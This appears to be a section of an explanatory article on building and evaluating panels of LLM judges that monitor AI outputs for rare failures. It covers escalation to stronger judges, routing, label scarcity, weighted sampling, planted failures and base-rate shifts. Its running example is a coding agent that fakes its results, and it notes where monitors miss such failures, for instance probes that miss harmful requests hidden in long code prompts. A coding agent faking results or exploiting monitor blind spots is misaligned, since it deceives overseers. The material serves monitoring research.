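A panel can also pass difficult cases to a stronger judge. In the example, the company could do this whenever the specialist or at least two generalists flag an output. These cases make up 1.6% of all outputs and include 962 of the 1,000 failures. If the stronger judge catches 90% of those failures and wrongly flags 1% of the sound outputs it reads, the company catches 866 failures with 150 false alarms. The fitted combination alone caught 914 failures, but with 1,479 false alarms.

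Kramár and colleagues tested a similar arrangement. A probe of the model's internal activations, which takes almost no compute, first scored each request. Requests with very low scores passed, those with very high scores triggered the safeguard, and the rest went to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide.

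If the company escalated only outputs with a recalibrated mean between, say, 0.5% and 50%, outputs flagged by the specialist alone would never reach the stronger judge. The escalation rule should depend on disagreement between the judges or on the highest score any of them gives, rather than on whether the average is near the middle.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) add to escalation a statistical guarantee that limits how often verdicts disagree with people. Their system compares pairs of responses, starting with a cheap judge. If the judge's confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to a stronger judge, and if no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. They set the thresholds with about 500 human labels. For each judge, they start with a very high threshold and lower it step by step, stopping before the upper confidence limit on the disagreement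 rate exceeds the allowed level.

On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the system's target was 85% agreement with people, compared with the 78% that GPT-4 reached when it judged every pair. The system met this target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It gave a verdict on 63% of pairs and used GPT-4 for only 17.5% of those verdicts.

This guarantee covers agreement on the items that the system judges, so it provides little assurance about rare failures. If 0.1% of items are failures, a judge that confidently passes everything would meet a 99% target and miss every failure. The same limit applies to *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), in which an uncertain judge searches the web for evidence and refers the item to a person if it is still uncertain. Looking for more evidence is still sensible for a monitor, which could fetch the execution log when the judges disagree.

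A guarantee about recall needs labelled failures. A panel that catches all 30 known failures could still miss nearly 10% of such failures in general. At a base rate of 0.1%, finding 30 failures by random labelling would take about 30,000 labels.

### Deciding which judges to call

Escalation can also start before the whole panel has voted. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) measure how much each judge reduces the squared error once the judges already chosen have voted. A judge that helps on most items votes on every item. A judge that helps only on a certain kind of item is a specialist and votes only on that kind. They treat a judge that adds nothing as a copy and drop it.

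| | Flat panel of all seven | Routed judges | Weights fitted to all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, squared error | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.180 |
| LLMBar, average calls per item | 7 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Jailbreak safety, squared error | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| Jailbreak safety, average calls per item | 7 | 2.3 | 7 |

Routing got most of the benefit of fitted weights with at most half the calls. It also protected the panel from duplicate judges. Adding four exact copies of one judge on LLMBar didn't change the routed result, but it raised the error of a jury weighted by estimated reliability from 0.206 to 0.286.

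The router can use only information that exists before the call. LLMBar labels its items by type, so the router could identify the adversarial ones from their labels. A coding monitor could send the specialist every transcript in which the agent edits a test file, but it can't send "the transcripts with faked results", because the specialist is needed to find those. The routes were also unstable. Even the most common ones appeared in only five or six of ten random splits of the data.

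This method would need a different stopping rule for rare failures. By default, it calls a judge only if doing so reduces the squared error by at least 0.005. At a base rate of 0.1%, assigning every output a 0.1% probability of failure already gives a squared error of just 0.001. Even a perfect judge couldn't reduce that by 0.005, so the method would call no judges. The developer would have to lower the threshold or measure the gain by misses and false alarms.

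### Why labels run out

Suppose a company labels 3,000 random outputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when r is 0.1%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, so a million outputs could still contain about 1,000 failures.

Labels on randomly chosen outputs are even less useful for fitting a combination. Among 10,000 such outputs, we should expect about 11 that only the specialist flagged, of which two or three would be failures. Eleven outputs are too few to tell a true failure rate of 23% from one of 5%.

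Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, proved that sampling higher-scoring items more often can't fully solve this problem. They studied systems in which a cheap model scores every item and an expensive one labels a sample. If a method that samples this way guarantees a certain recall on every possible dataset, it must have low precision on datasets with few positive items. In a monitor, failures might be scattered among the low-scoring outputs, where the sample would rarely find them, so the monitor can guarantee recall only by flagging almost everything.

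Their practical solution lets the user ignore score ranges where positive items are very sparse. This worked on their data, which included a set of 50,000 images with a base rate of 0.1%, because the positive images were concentrated at very high scores. Whether it would work for a panel depends on how the judges' scores are combined. With the recalibrated mean, the failures that only the specialist detects fall in a group with a 0.15% failure rate, which the method might ignore. With the fitted combination, they fall in a group with a 23% failure rate.

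### Labelling the suspicious outputs first

The company can find many more failures by labelling mostly suspicious outputs. Suppose it has a million outputs and labels 1,000 that the specialist flagged, 1,000 that at least three generalists flagged but the specialist didn't, and 1,000 from the rest. The first group should contain about 231 failures and the second about 561, compared with about three in a random sample of 3,000.

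To estimate rates for all outputs, the company then has to weight each label by the number of outputs it represents. A label in the first group represents 1.3 outputs, and one in the last group almost 1,000. This weighting corrects the distortion but makes the result depend heavily on a few labels. The last group contains 86 failures in nearly a million outputs, so its sample will probably contain none. If it does contain one, the estimated total rises from about 900 failures to 1,900.

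In *Lumen-bench* (2026), a person checked 83 of an LLM judge's verdicts on responses in Portuguese. One of the things they checked for was a "say-do gap", where a model's words don't match its actions. The judge had found this gap in 8.6% of responses, while the weighted human labels gave 12.9%, with an interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. More than half of the 12.9% came from two labels in a category that made up 86% of all responses.

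The same problem limits what the company can learn about recall. If the 1,000 labels in the last group are all clean, that group could still contain almost 3,000 failures, and the panel's recall could be as low as 23%. To show that recall is above 80%, the company would need about 13,000 labels from that group, all of them clean. At least one would probably be a failure, and the company would then need even more labels.

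Labelling the sample with an LLM instead of people costs less but adds another source of error. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) points out that, for rare violations, the labeller's false alarms distort the measured rate much more than its misses do. If the true rate is 0.1%, a labeller with 80% recall and a 0.5% false alarm rate will report 0.58%. The equation that Jain and colleagues used to correct their judges' counts recovers the 0.1% exactly if the recall and false alarm rate entered are right. If the developer thinks the false alarm rate is 0.4%, the corrected figure is 0.23%, more than twice the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses a judge's recall and false alarm rate, combining a few human labels with many from the judge.

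### Planting failures

A developer can also create failures on purpose, for example by editing transcripts so that the agent fakes its results. Nobody has to search for these failures or label them. With 300 planted failures, a measured recall of 70% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The developer can still measure the false alarm rate on ordinary outputs.

Planted failures may be easier to catch than real ones, or of a different kind. If the developer in the example plants only failures that the generalists can see, the recalibrated mean catches 92% of them but only 62% of real failures. Fitting a combination to the planted set would do more damage, because the specialist would flag planted failures no more often than sound outputs, so the regression would give its flags no weight.

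Kramár and colleagues found a similar gap between short and long inputs. One of their probes, trained and tuned on short requests, missed 10% of short attacks. When they inserted harmful requests into very long prompts full of code, it missed 88% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of the short attacks and 6% of the long ones. Training a probe on long inputs cut its miss rate on them to 1%, but made training 22 times as expensive. They also found probe designs that worked well on long inputs after being trained only on short ones.

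Other methods get the model to produce its own rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, which fails more often, then weights each output by how likely the real model would be to produce it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) devotes more of its samples to partly written outputs that seem likely to end in failure, and needs no second model. The paper notes that a one-in-a-million behaviour may still occur thousands of times a day.

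These failures are more realistic than edited transcripts, but they still have to be detected. *Estimating Tail Risks* uses an LLM judge and lists the judge's mistakes as a source of error. If every judge on the panel misses a certain kind of failure, a similar judge will probably miss it in the sample too.

### When the base rate changes

Planting failures or labelling mostly suspicious outputs changes the share of failures in the data, so a model fitted without weights will give probabilities that are much too high. If the developer took failures and sound outputs at random within each class, the correction is to multiply the odds by

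[π/(1 − π)]/[s/(1 − s)],

where π is the base rate in use and s is the share of failures in the fitting data. Suppose half of the fitting data are failures and the model gives an output 99%. If only 0.1% of outputs are failures in use, the odds fall from 99 to 0.099, which is a probability of 9%. An alarm set at 10% would not go off.

The base rate can also change while the panel is in use, perhaps because the company updates its coding agent. If failures become three times as common, the true chance of failure after a flag from the specialist alone rises from 23% to 47%. If the failure rate falls to 0.03%, that chance drops to 8%, and the alarm should no longer respond to such flags. The same formula gives the new probabilities, but only if the mix of failures stays the same. An update that removed only the failures the generalists can see would leave the specialist's flags almost as informative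 as before.

The company can watch for such changes by counting alarms. With the fitted combination, it should expect about 2,400 alarms per million outputs, or about 4,200 if failures tripled. More false alarms could cause the same increase, but the company could distinguish the two explanations by reading 200 of the alarms. About 130 would be real failures if failures had tripled, compared with about 43 if only false alarms had increased.
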